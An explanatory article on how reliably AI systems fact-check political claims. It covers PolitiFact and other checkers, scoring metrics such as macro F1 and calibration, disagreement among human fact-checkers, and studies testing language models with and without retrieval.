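# How reliable AI systems are at judging political claims, and how far people trust their verdicts

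## What it means for an AI system to judge a claim

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true. Newspapers and magazines have long checked their own copy before printing it. In the early 2000s, independent organisations in the United States began to check politicians' public statements and publish the results, usually with a label. PolitiFact, which started in 2007, uses six labels: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and, for statements that are ridiculous as well as wrong, Pants on Fire. AI systems now do a version of this work. Anyone can paste a senator's statement into a chatbot and get a label and a paragraph of reasons within seconds.

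In fact-checking, a claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and a verdict is the label a checker gives it. Reaching a verdict takes several steps, and a human or machine checker can make a mistake at any of them.

### One claim, from post to verdict

In December 2024 Congress was days away from a shutdown, which closes much of the federal government when lawmakers fail to pass a spending bill. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, wrote on X that shutdowns are not "efficient or cost effective". She added that the 2013 and 2018 shutdowns, "again led by House Republicans", had "cost our economy billions of dollars each". *Fact-check*, a PolitiFact article by Sherman and Jacobson (2024), rated the claim about cost True. The claim is ordinary, but it includes a number. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) note in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, the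 plan for a yearly contest in automated fact-checking, that language models verify numerical claims less well than other claims, and that including a number makes a statement seem more credible.

A checker first has to find a claim it can check. Jacobs's line about efficiency was mostly a jibe at the Department of Government Efficiency, the advisory body that Elon Musk was then about to lead. The cost is checkable. So is the aside about who led the shutdowns, but PolitiFact's verdict does not cover it, although a reader who sees "True" next to the post could easily think it does. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) distinguish a checkable claim, for which evidence is readily available, from a check-worthy one, whose truth the public would want to know. "I woke up at 7 am today" is not checkable because such evidence is lacking. Check-worthiness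 is a matter of judgement, and it varies between social groups and over time. A system that learns it from journalists' past choices may also learn their habits, such as seeing less need to verify stories from men.

The next step is to work out what the claim means, and most of the difficulty is in the word "cost". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with nonpartisan analysis, estimated that the five-week shutdown of 2018–19 cut economic output by $11 billion over two quarters. It expected $8 billion of that to be recovered once agencies reopened and workers received their back pay, leaving $3 billion permanently lost. Steny Hoyer, then the House Majority Leader, cited the same estimate but gave the cost as $11 billion without qualification. FactCheck.org, in *Hoyer Inflates CBO’s Shutdown Cost Estimate* (2019), rated his claim "Not the Whole Story". Jacobs's claim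 held up better on the same evidence because her vaguer word, "billions", is correct for either figure.

Her claim about 2013 is somewhat less well supported. Sherman and Jacobson cite a Moody's Analytics estimate of a $20 billion hit in one quarter, but they give no figure for what the economy later regained. If "cost" means permanent loss, the support for that half of the claim comes mainly from Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist they interviewed, who put the overall loss from a typical shutdown in the single-digit billions. The same ambiguity arose with the next shutdown. The Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) gives three figures for a six-week closure: $54 billion of federal spending delayed, $28 billion less output in the quarter, and $11 billion of output never recovered. A system that has not defined "cost" can return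 any of these and cite a good source.

Jacobs's post named no source, so the checker has to find the evidence. Sherman and Jacobson got figures from her office, read government reports and wrote to economists across the political spectrum. Guo and colleagues point out that automated systems tend to assume that Wikipedia, or whatever a search engine returns, is reliable. Official statements can be wrong too. In October 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government shutdown then under way was costing $15 billion a day. He meant $15 billion a week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cost of government shutdown will be a fraction of Bessent’s estimate* (2025). A program that found his first remark but missed the correction would overstate his intended figure sevenfold.

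Even the corrected figure has to be weighed against other estimates. Fifteen billion dollars a week comes to $90 billion over six weeks, about three times the drop in output that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected for the quarter, so confusing temporary with permanent losses doesn't fully explain the gap. The checker can't look up the real answer either. In past shutdowns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown*, government statisticians could isolate only the effect on the hours that federal employees worked. Other effects have to be estimated with economic models, and someone has to judge which model deserves more weight. Counting sources is a poor substitute for that judgment, since a hundred news stories can all repeat the same CBO estimate.

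The checker then picks a label. On PolitiFact's scale, True means that a statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, while Mostly True means that it is accurate but needs clarification. Holtz-Eakin also told Sherman and Jacobson that a loss of some billions is modest in an economy of more than $27 trillion. They evidently did not think the statement needed that clarification, but another careful checker might have chosen Mostly True, and professionals do disagree over neighbouring labels. For machines, Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because a system that never examined the quality of its evidence has shown only that the claim agrees with that evidence.

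Last, the checker writes a justification, which can be flawed even when the verdict is right. Guo and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the system reached its answer. A language model that had learned PolitiFact's ruling on Jacobs during training could write a fluent paragraph about CBO estimates that played no part in its choice of label. The paragraph would persuade people but wouldn't help anyone work out whether the model can check claims. Writing a full article is harder still. When Struß and colleagues added article-writing to their contest, they reported that machine-written fact-checks lagged well behind those of experts, especially in building a coherent argument from the evidence.

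### From separate classifiers to a single answer

Before 2023, researchers usually built a separate program for each step, or for one step only. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) described ClaimBuster, which scored every sentence of the 2016 presidential debates for how likely it was to contain a claim worth checking. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, used LIAR, a collection of 12,836 PolitiFact statements, to train classifiers that guessed a statement's label from its wording and facts about the speaker, without any evidence. The best classifier was right 27.4% of the time, against 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had people write 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia sentences, and built a pipeline that found pages, selected sentences and classified the claim. It gave the right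 label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% if it also had to produce the right evidence, so many of its correct answers lacked proper support. Because the parts were separate, the team could replace one at a time with the human answer, which showed that selecting the sentences was the hardest part.

A large language model does all of this in one answer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a claim and the name of the person who made it. They asked for one of PolitiFact's six labels, or "not enough information", and a short justification. Jacobs's claim is one of the paper's examples. Some models relied only on what they had learned in training, while others could use retrieval, in which software finds documents, by web search or in a database, and gives them to the model before it answers.

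These arrangements test different things. A model working from memory may have been trained on the CBO's estimate, on PolitiFact's ruling, or on neither, and its answer can look the same in each case. A model with web search may check the claim itself or may just find a fact-checker's published verdict. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles that included the verdicts, so a high score with that database mainly shows that a model can match a claim to the right summary and read the verdict.

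Asking a model for a single answer is inexpensive and convenient, but nobody can examine the sentence-selection step separately to see whether it caused an error. Some researchers have therefore returned to separate steps, with a language model in each role. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly small, openly available models on 300 real claims with the evidence already collected. In the most elaborate procedure, models proposed quotations for and against the claim, another model checked them, and ordinary code derived the verdict. This procedure was right on 153 to 164 claims, depending on which model filled which role. A single reading by one of the small models was right on 186, and a vote over five such readings on 196. The elaborate procedure did worse mostly because it left almost half of the claims undecided.

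### Counting the errors

Whether declining counts as a failure depends on how one keeps score. Suppose an AI checker rules on 100 claims, and human checkers have already labelled 60 of them true and 40 false. Each human verdict serves as the reference label, the answer against which the machine is scored. (Half-truths are left out to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Reference label | AI rules "true" | AI rules "false" | AI declines | Total |
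|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 48 | 6 (false alarms) | 6 | 60 |
| False | 4 (misses) | 32 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 38 | 10 | 100 |

A false alarm is a true claim that the checker rules false, and a miss is a false claim that it rules true. The checker abstains when it gives neither verdict. Suppose it abstains on 10 of 100 claims and judges 80 correctly. It is then right on 80% of all the claims and 89% of those it decided, and a developer can quote the higher figure.

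The base rate is the share of claims in the set that are false, here 40%. It affects how often a "false" verdict is wrong. Of the 38 claims that the checker rules false, 6 are in fact true, or about one in six. If the same checker judged 100 claims of which only 10 were false, and made each kind of error at the same rate, it would catch 8 of the false claims and wrongly rule 9 of the 90 true ones false. Its accuracy would be 89%, but more than half of its "false" verdicts (9 of 17) would be wrong. A score from a set with many false claims is therefore a poor guide to how the checker would do on ordinary political speech.

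Abstention is sometimes the right answer. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. But a checker can also abstain on most of the claims it should judge. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date, on 40 political headlines. It would have looked excellent if tested only on the 20 false headlines, because it called 18 of them false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13.

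Confidence calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the checker in the table attaches a probability to each of its 90 decided verdicts. It gives 98% for fifty of them, of which 49 are right, and 78% for the other forty, of which 31 are right. The checker is well calibrated, and its probabilities are useful because nine of the ten errors are among the less confident verdicts, where a person could look for them. If it gave 89% for every verdict, it would be just as well calibrated, but the probabilities would not help anyone find the errors.

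A reader's trust can also be well or badly calibrated. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a system matches its reliability in each case. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. A reader who accepts all 90 verdicts over-relies ten times, once for each wrong verdict. Another reader knows that the checker is right 89% of the time, and so accepts 80 of its verdicts at random. This reader's overall level of trust is about right but helps little, because on average they still accept about nine of the ten wrong verdicts and reject about nine right ones. To calibrate trust well, a reader needs some way to tell which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

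### Why it matters now

Human fact-checking is slow. Hassan and colleagues estimate that a typical article takes about a day, and contrast this with the two and a half hours a phrase in the news typically takes to reach blogs. Fact-checking is also losing money and reach. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) quotes Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, as telling reporters that Meta had valued the checkers' independence "up until this morning". As PolitiFact described the programme, outside organisations chose posts to check, did their own reporting and rated what they found. Meta then showed the false or misleading posts to fewer people and notified those who had shared them. Meta also paid the organisations, most of them non-profits, and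 some depended heavily on that income.

Chatbots answer questions about any claim at any hour, and X users can ask one, Grok, in the middle of an argument. But chatbots do not fully replace the fact-checking that Meta stopped buying. A model with web search that finds PolitiFact's article on Jacobs relies on a day's work by two reporters, and if fewer reporters do such work, models will have less to find.

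AI fact-checking is also a test case for machines overseeing people, whereas people who worry about advanced AI usually ask how humans can oversee machines. A machine rules on what someone says, and other people act on the ruling: a platform hides a post, or a voter thinks less of a candidate. Similar arrangements are possible wherever an institution has more human conduct to judge than its staff can handle. Political claims are a good place to study them because professionals have already ruled on so many; DeVerna and colleagues gathered 24,611 from PolitiFact alone. Outsiders can therefore count the machine's errors and see whom they harm. Readers go on believing a false claim if the machine misses it, and the speaker is the first person harmed when it marks a true claim false.

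## Who decides what the right answer is

To count an AI system's errors, researchers need a list of right answers, and in political fact-checking that list nearly always comes from human fact-checkers. DeVerna and colleagues, for example, counted a chatbot as wrong if it called a claim False and PolitiFact had called it Half True, even if the chatbot had the better case. The published accuracy of an AI fact-checker is therefore its rate of agreement with a particular group of journalists, which measures accuracy well only if those journalists are usually right.

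Fact-checking organisations follow broadly similar rules. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) lists the common ones: check discrete factual statements, not opinions; rely on recognised authorities (in practice, official or academic sources); and publish all the evidence, so that any reasonable observer could repeat the analysis. Scholars have argued since 2013 over whether a second observer would reach the same verdict, and whether agreement would prove anything.

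### The dispute over method

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that political fact-checking lacks a sound method, partly because journalists pick statements that strike them as interesting or doubtful, with no sampling rule. A count of one senator's False ratings therefore can't show that she is less honest than a colleague.

A checker also has to decide where a claim begins and ends. One sentence can contain several facts, which a checker may rate together or separately. PolitiFact, for example, published a single verdict on Representative Jacobs's post about shutdowns. A checker who rated the cost in 2013, the cost in 2018 and the aside about House Republicans separately might well have published three different labels.

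Uscinski and Butler also objected to rating predictions, since the events that would make them true or false haven't happened yet. Claims about causes are hard to rate for a related reason. The claim that a shutdown "cost our economy billions" compares the actual economy with one that had no shutdown, which nobody can observe. Uscinski and Butler argued that all these practices assume facts are unambiguous and leave politicians nothing to genuinely debate.

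Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that the critics had overgeneralised and had offered anecdotes where they needed counts. Her research compared verdicts on television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns and found them highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from 2008 ads and 97 from 2012 ads that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker had examined. The organisations agreed 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the year and on which of them had checked a claim.

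Those percentages somewhat overstate how consistent fact-checkers are. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that Amazeen had treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so a checker who found a small omission counted as agreeing with one who found an outright falsehood. Checkers will also often agree by chance when most of the claims are doubtful. If two checkers each picked 80% of claims at random to find fault with, they would agree on about 68% of the claims.

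Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, argued that fact-checkers who share a political bias will agree with each other whether or not they are right, so their agreement can't establish accuracy. He also objected that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about contested causes. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, extended the argument to researchers who treat fact-checkers' verdicts as a stand-in for truth. They suggested that researchers test how well the verdicts track the truth, and that they call a claim "disputed by fact-checkers" if that is all they know about it. The same advice would suit anyone who tests AI systems on a fact-checker's archive.

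Uscinski is right that agreement between checkers doesn't prove accuracy, but the possibility that they share a bias isn't evidence that they do. Disagreement does show an error, because two incompatible verdicts on the same claim can't both be right.

### How often fact-checkers agree

The Washington Post's Fact Checker gives misleading statements between one and four Pinocchios. In 2017 Chloe Lim, a doctoral student at Stanford, circulated a preliminary comparison of its ratings with PolitiFact's. She reported that 14 of 70 statements had completely opposite ratings, and headline writers mocked fact-checkers for disagreeing about what was true. Poynter found no such opposites in her tables. Lim had converted both sets of ratings to a five-point scale, and no claim had the best score from one organisation and either of the two worst from the other. The opposites appeared only when she divided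 the scale in half, which put some neighbouring ratings on opposite sides. Four of them were claims that PolitiFact called Mostly False and the Post gave Two Pinocchios.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact with 325 from The Washington Post. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two organisations gave 49 of them the same rating and another 22 a similar one. They agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but agreed less often on the ambiguous statements in between.

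Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, made a much larger comparison. They used software to find matching claims among 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site known for investigating internet rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all from 2016 to August 2022. They found 749 matches, of which 521 (69.6%) had the same rating, and read the other 228 to see why the ratings differed. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a label that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned or Satire. In 57, the claims were not really the same. For example, Snopes had rated "five people died" in the Capitol riot True, and PolitiFact had rated "only one person died" False. Another 59 cases came from differences of focus and 13 from timing, and the one remaining case was a contradiction.

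Fact-checkers are less interchangeable for scoring an AI system than one contradiction in 749 pairs suggests. Excluding the 57 mismatched pairs, Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating about 75% of the time, and some of the remaining differences are real. For example, both found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, because their salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. An AI system that answered "False" would therefore be marked correct if scored against Snopes but incorrect if scored against PolitiFact.

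The disagreement is concentrated in the middle of the scale. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of statements Donald Trump made during his first term. For the 109 statements rated on both scales, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no relationship. Agreement was almost perfect on statements that PolitiFact called Pants on Fire, but the Post's ratings of statements that PolitiFact called Half True looked random. For example, the Post gave Trump's claim "I've won awards on environmental protection" four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it Half True. He had received an award for giving away land in New York State.

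The middle of the scale is harder partly because it takes more judgment. One decisive fact is enough to show that a statement is false, but to call it Half True, a checker has to decide how much of it is accurate, what it leaves out and how far the omission would mislead a reader. Two careful people can weigh these things differently. Fact-checkers' scales also don't match exactly. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that Two Pinocchios could correspond to Half True or to Mostly False. And a checker who tends to be a notch harsher or kinder can shift a middle rating in either direction, but a rating at the end of the scale in only one.

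These studies all compare published fact-checks, and fact-checkers can read each other's work. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three professional fact-checkers to research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking, and to rate each one true, misleading, false or can't tell. All three agreed on 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Any two of them thus agreed about 63% of the time on average. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.38. This level of agreement is fairly typical of hired checkers. In *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026), three who graded posts that users had asked Grok about agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The checkers in the 2021 study also rated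 articles on a finer accuracy scale, and those ratings correlated less for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

Allen and colleagues also provide some evidence on Uscinski's charge of shared bias. They asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles from the headline and opening lines, then averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers from left and right. When people could see who had published the article, the average rating from a group of 22 matched the fact-checkers' average more closely than the fact-checkers matched each other. If the fact-checkers' verdicts were mainly a product of liberal politics, a politically balanced group should have disagreed with them more. However, individuals who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more, which gives the charge some support.

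### Which claims get checked

A fact-checker's archive would be an unrepresentative sample of political speech even if every published verdict were right. PolitiFact considers whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong when choosing what to check. FactCheck.org typically drops a claim once it appears to be true. Markowitz and colleagues used a Washington Post database of 30,573 statements by Trump, in which the Post had set out to record only false or misleading ones.

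Lee and colleagues found that only 10.95% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 28.65% of Snopes's were True or Mostly True. The two organisations check different claims, so these figures don't show that PolitiFact is the harsher judge. Nor do they show that politicians are truthful only a tenth of the time. Markowitz and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of PolitiFact's checks on Trump and found that Snopes had covered 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, with no disagreement about whether any of them was true.

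Claims that the public doubts appear to be true far more often than those PolitiFact checks. Wack and Warren studied posts on X that users asked Grok to fact-check in January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Grok can be wrong, and people don't ask about posts at random, but a few errors would not explain the gap between 51% and PolitiFact's 11%.

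The scarcity of true claims makes it hard to see whether an AI system wrongly finds fault with true statements. A program that found fault with every statement would match PolitiFact on 89% of its articles, if only True and Mostly True counted as a pass. All its false alarms would be in the other 11%. The true claims in the archive are also unusual, because they had to sound doubtful enough for a journalist to spend a day on them. A system could misjudge many of these and still correctly judge the ordinary true statements that fill most speeches, but hardly any archive contains such statements.

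### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Errors in the reference labels limit how well any AI system can score. Suppose two human checkers each judge the same 1,000 claims as true or false, and each gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 810 claims (90% of 90%) and both are wrong on 10 (10% of 10%). Because there are only two possible verdicts, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 820 claims, or 82%.

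Suppose a developer scores an AI system that is right 95% of the time against one of these people. The claims divide up as follows:

| | Reference label right | Reference label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system matches the reference label on 855 + 5 = 860 claims, for a measured accuracy of 86%. It is marked wrong on the other 140, but on 95 of those, more than two-thirds, it was right and the human was wrong. In general, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the reference label with probability *r*, the expected score is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). With *r* at 90%, a perfect system would score 90%. Nobody knows the value of *r* for PolitiFact or anyone else, though it is presumably higher for flat falsehoods than for half-truths.

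The calculation assumes independent errors, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong about a claim whether or not the human is. The AI would score 95% if all 50 of its errors fell on claims that the human also got wrong, and 85% if none did. The most worrying case is a system that has learned to reproduce the human's verdicts, or finds them with a web search. It would score 100% while being right 90% of the time, and so rank above a system that never made a mistake.

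Human checkers don't work independently either. PolitiFact's 2021 article on a rumour about the rapper DMX cited Snopes's earlier check of the same rumour. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence of accuracy, which is Uscinski's objection. Two checkers who agree on 82% of claims may each be right 90% of the time, or they may each be right 80% of the time and make the same mistake on 11% of claims.

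The assumption fails even if nobody copies, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose everyone gets 800 of the 1,000 claims right, and the human checker guesses at random on the other 200. The human is then right about 90% of the time. But any AI system, however good or bad, will agree with the human on about 100 of the hard claims. A perfect system and one that guesses on every hard claim would therefore both score about 90% on the test.

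In the study by Allen and colleagues, crowds were worse at telling true articles from the rest when the three professionals disagreed. For the 102 articles on which the professionals were unanimous, a large enough crowd would rate a random true article above a random one that wasn't true at least 90% of the time. For the other 105, the figure was between 74% and 78%. The researchers concluded that perfect prediction might be impossible for those articles because the professionals disagreed about them.

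Using several human checkers raises the score an accurate AI system can reach. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time, and the AI system that is right 95% of the time would score about 92.5% against it. Another remedy is to re-examine every claim on which the AI and the human differ, much as Lee and colleagues read through their 228 mismatched ratings. In the example above, a careful review would credit the AI with the 95 right answers that had been marked wrong. It would miss the 5 claims that both got wrong, and there would be far more of these if the AI had learned its mistakes from the human.

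### Missing evidence, ambiguous words and disputed values

The arithmetic is also based on the assumption that every claim has a correct verdict. Whether a contested claim has one depends on what people disagree about.

Some claims have a right answer that fact-checkers can't yet establish. A rumour spread that DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it Unproven on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, and both verdicts may have been correct when published. Checkers can only rule on the evidence available, so a fair reference label for such a claim needs a date. An AI system that answered "unproven" on 9 April should not lose a point because of PolitiFact's later verdict.

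Predictions belong here too, but they can't be checked until the evidence comes in. For some causal claims, such as how much a shutdown cost, the evidence may never settle the question. A checker can still say that a figure lies far outside every serious estimate, but when the serious estimates disagree, the correct verdict may be that nobody knows which is right.

Ambiguous wording causes a different problem, which more evidence can't solve. The one outright contradiction that Lee and colleagues found concerned a 2014 column by Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's cabinet. He had written that anyone "caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he said illegal immigrants caught voting should be stripped of citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while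 PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Each verdict is defensible on its own reading, and no single label is correct until someone chooses which reading to use. The best answer gives both readings and a verdict for each. Most tests can't give credit for such an answer, so a system has to pick one reading, and luck determines whether it is marked correct.

A dispute about values has no correct true-or-false verdict, even if everyone has the same evidence and understands the words in the same way. Two economists can accept every figure in a government report and still disagree about whether the national debt is too high, because one of them cares more about the burden on future taxpayers. A checker should check the figures but give no verdict on whether the debt is too high. Fact-checkers don't always draw the line between facts and values in the same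 place. In a 2015 study that Lee and colleagues summarise, Marietta, Barker and Bowser found that three American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism.

Values also affect ratings of ordinary factual claims, since a checker choosing between Half True and a harsher rating has to decide how bad an exaggeration is. The Post and PolitiFact could have agreed on every detail of the land Trump donated and still rated his boast about environmental awards differently.

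## How accurate AI verdicts are on political claims

In an early test of a chatbot as a fact-checker, run by PolitiFact in May 2023, the free version of ChatGPT agreed with PolitiFact's rating on half of 40 claims (Abels, 2023, *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*). ChatGPT gave a rating of False to the claim that George Washington had ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops, on the grounds that vaccines didn't exist yet. PolitiFact had rated it Mostly True because he had ordered an older form of inoculation. That version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web and had no information from after September 2021.

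Later tests cover thousands of claims, and many of the models can search the web, but scores still vary widely. In one study, AI systems agreed with PolitiFact on 20% to 92% of claims, depending on the model and what the researchers let it read.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's scale

In that study, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from early 2025 or earlier, on the same 6,137 claims from 18 years of PolitiFact's archive. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or abstain.

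Their main score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every label equal weight, however rare it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are false and 20 are true, and that a checker calls 90 of them false and 10 true:

| Label | Claims that deserve it | Times the checker used it | Times it was right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 80 | 90 | 78 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
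| True | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Precision is how often the checker was right when it used a label. Recall is the share of claims deserving a label that received it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower one. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.73. The checker's accuracy is 86%, even though it recognised only 8 of the 20 true claims. A checker that called everything false would be 80% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

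The numbers are lower with six labels. On the 6,137 claims, a program that always answered False would agree with PolitiFact 31% of the time and have a macro F1 of 0.08. A program that picked labels at random would have a macro F1 of about 0.16.

Working from memory alone, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, so the worst did no better than chance. The smallest, a version of Meta's Llama, rated about 70% of the claims Mostly False and almost none True. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 0.26 and agreed with PolitiFact on 27% of the claims, fewer than if it had answered False every time.

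Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did only slightly better. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score when answering from memory, 0.38. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.31 against 0.25 for its standard one, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.27, and Google's reasoning version of Gemini did slightly worse than the ordinary version. This is roughly what one would expect if the models lacked facts, since longer reasoning can't supply a budget figure that a model never learned.

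Web search made a large difference for OpenAI's models and none for Google's. The database that DeVerna and colleagues built from summaries of PolitiFact's articles made a large difference for nearly everyone. These are the macro F1 scores for the four models they tested in every condition, with six summaries supplied for each claim in the database conditions:

| Model | Memory alone | Web search | Database | Web search and database |
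|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues suspect that Gemini's searches rarely found anything useful, because only 14 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 6,137 answers included a link. The missing links are weak evidence by themselves, since Gemini's built-in search tools don't expose their results, according to *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026). A model could in principle have read a page without the answer showing it. But Gemini's scores didn't rise either, so any pages it read did not help.

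GPT-4o mini did worse with the database and web search together than with the database alone, apparently because searching made it use the summaries less effectively.

OpenAI's search models cited mostly fact-checking sites, followed by news outlets and government websites. PolitiFact was the most common source. NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources "generally credible", according to the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

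The sources also leaned left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They measured lean by who had shared each site's links on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). PolitiFact scored about −0.3. The score describes a site's audience, so it can't show that the site's reporting is slanted or wrong. But DeVerna and colleagues point out that a lean like this could still make some readers trust a checker less.

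### Looking up a verdict and reaching one

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than by their reasoning. The database results seem to support this conclusion. Once the models had the summaries, most scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and models whose scores had differed a good deal when they answered from memory scored almost the same.

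However, the "right information" included the answer, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the six summaries the software supplied included the one about that claim, usually at the top of the list. A model could therefore have agreed with PolitiFact on nearly every claim by copying its verdicts. With these summaries, GPT-4o agreed on only 86% of claims.

Much of the shortfall was in claims that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, the lowest rating on its scale. The best system, GPT-4o with both web search and the database, correctly labeled only 64% of these claims, compared with at least 93% for each of the other five labels. It seems to have called most of those it missed False. The software also found the matching summary less often for Pants on Fire claims. Neither problem is much evidence of whether a model can tell truth from falsehood.

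Looking up existing verdicts is still useful because politicians repeat themselves, and a tool that recognises an old falsehood in new words would save reporters time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, told Abels in 2023 that it was developing tools that might do this. But a model that can find and repeat a journalist's verdict may be unable to judge a claim itself, and the database experiment can't distinguish between these abilities.

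Some simple changes to the experiment would show how well the models judge claims without PolitiFact's verdicts. The researchers could delete the verdicts from the summaries, or remove the matching summary and leave only the related ones. A better test would be to ask the models about claims on the day politicians make them, then wait for PolitiFact to publish. The researchers report none of these tests in their 2025 preprint, and they acknowledge that the models might do worse on breaking news.

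Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a small open model 293 claims from three collections, along with evidence chosen by human annotators but not the correct verdicts. One collection, AVeriTeC, consists of real claims that circulated in public. The model judged 65% of those correctly, or about 71% without a set of automatic rules that sometimes overturned its verdicts. When it had to find its own evidence in the full collections of documents, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the collection.

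DeVerna and colleagues are therefore right that finding evidence is a large part of the problem. But the model of Pavlíček and colleagues still misjudged about three in ten real claims even when given the annotators' evidence, so access to information is not the only limit. A larger model would presumably do better. One of the stranger failures involved a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right sentence, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

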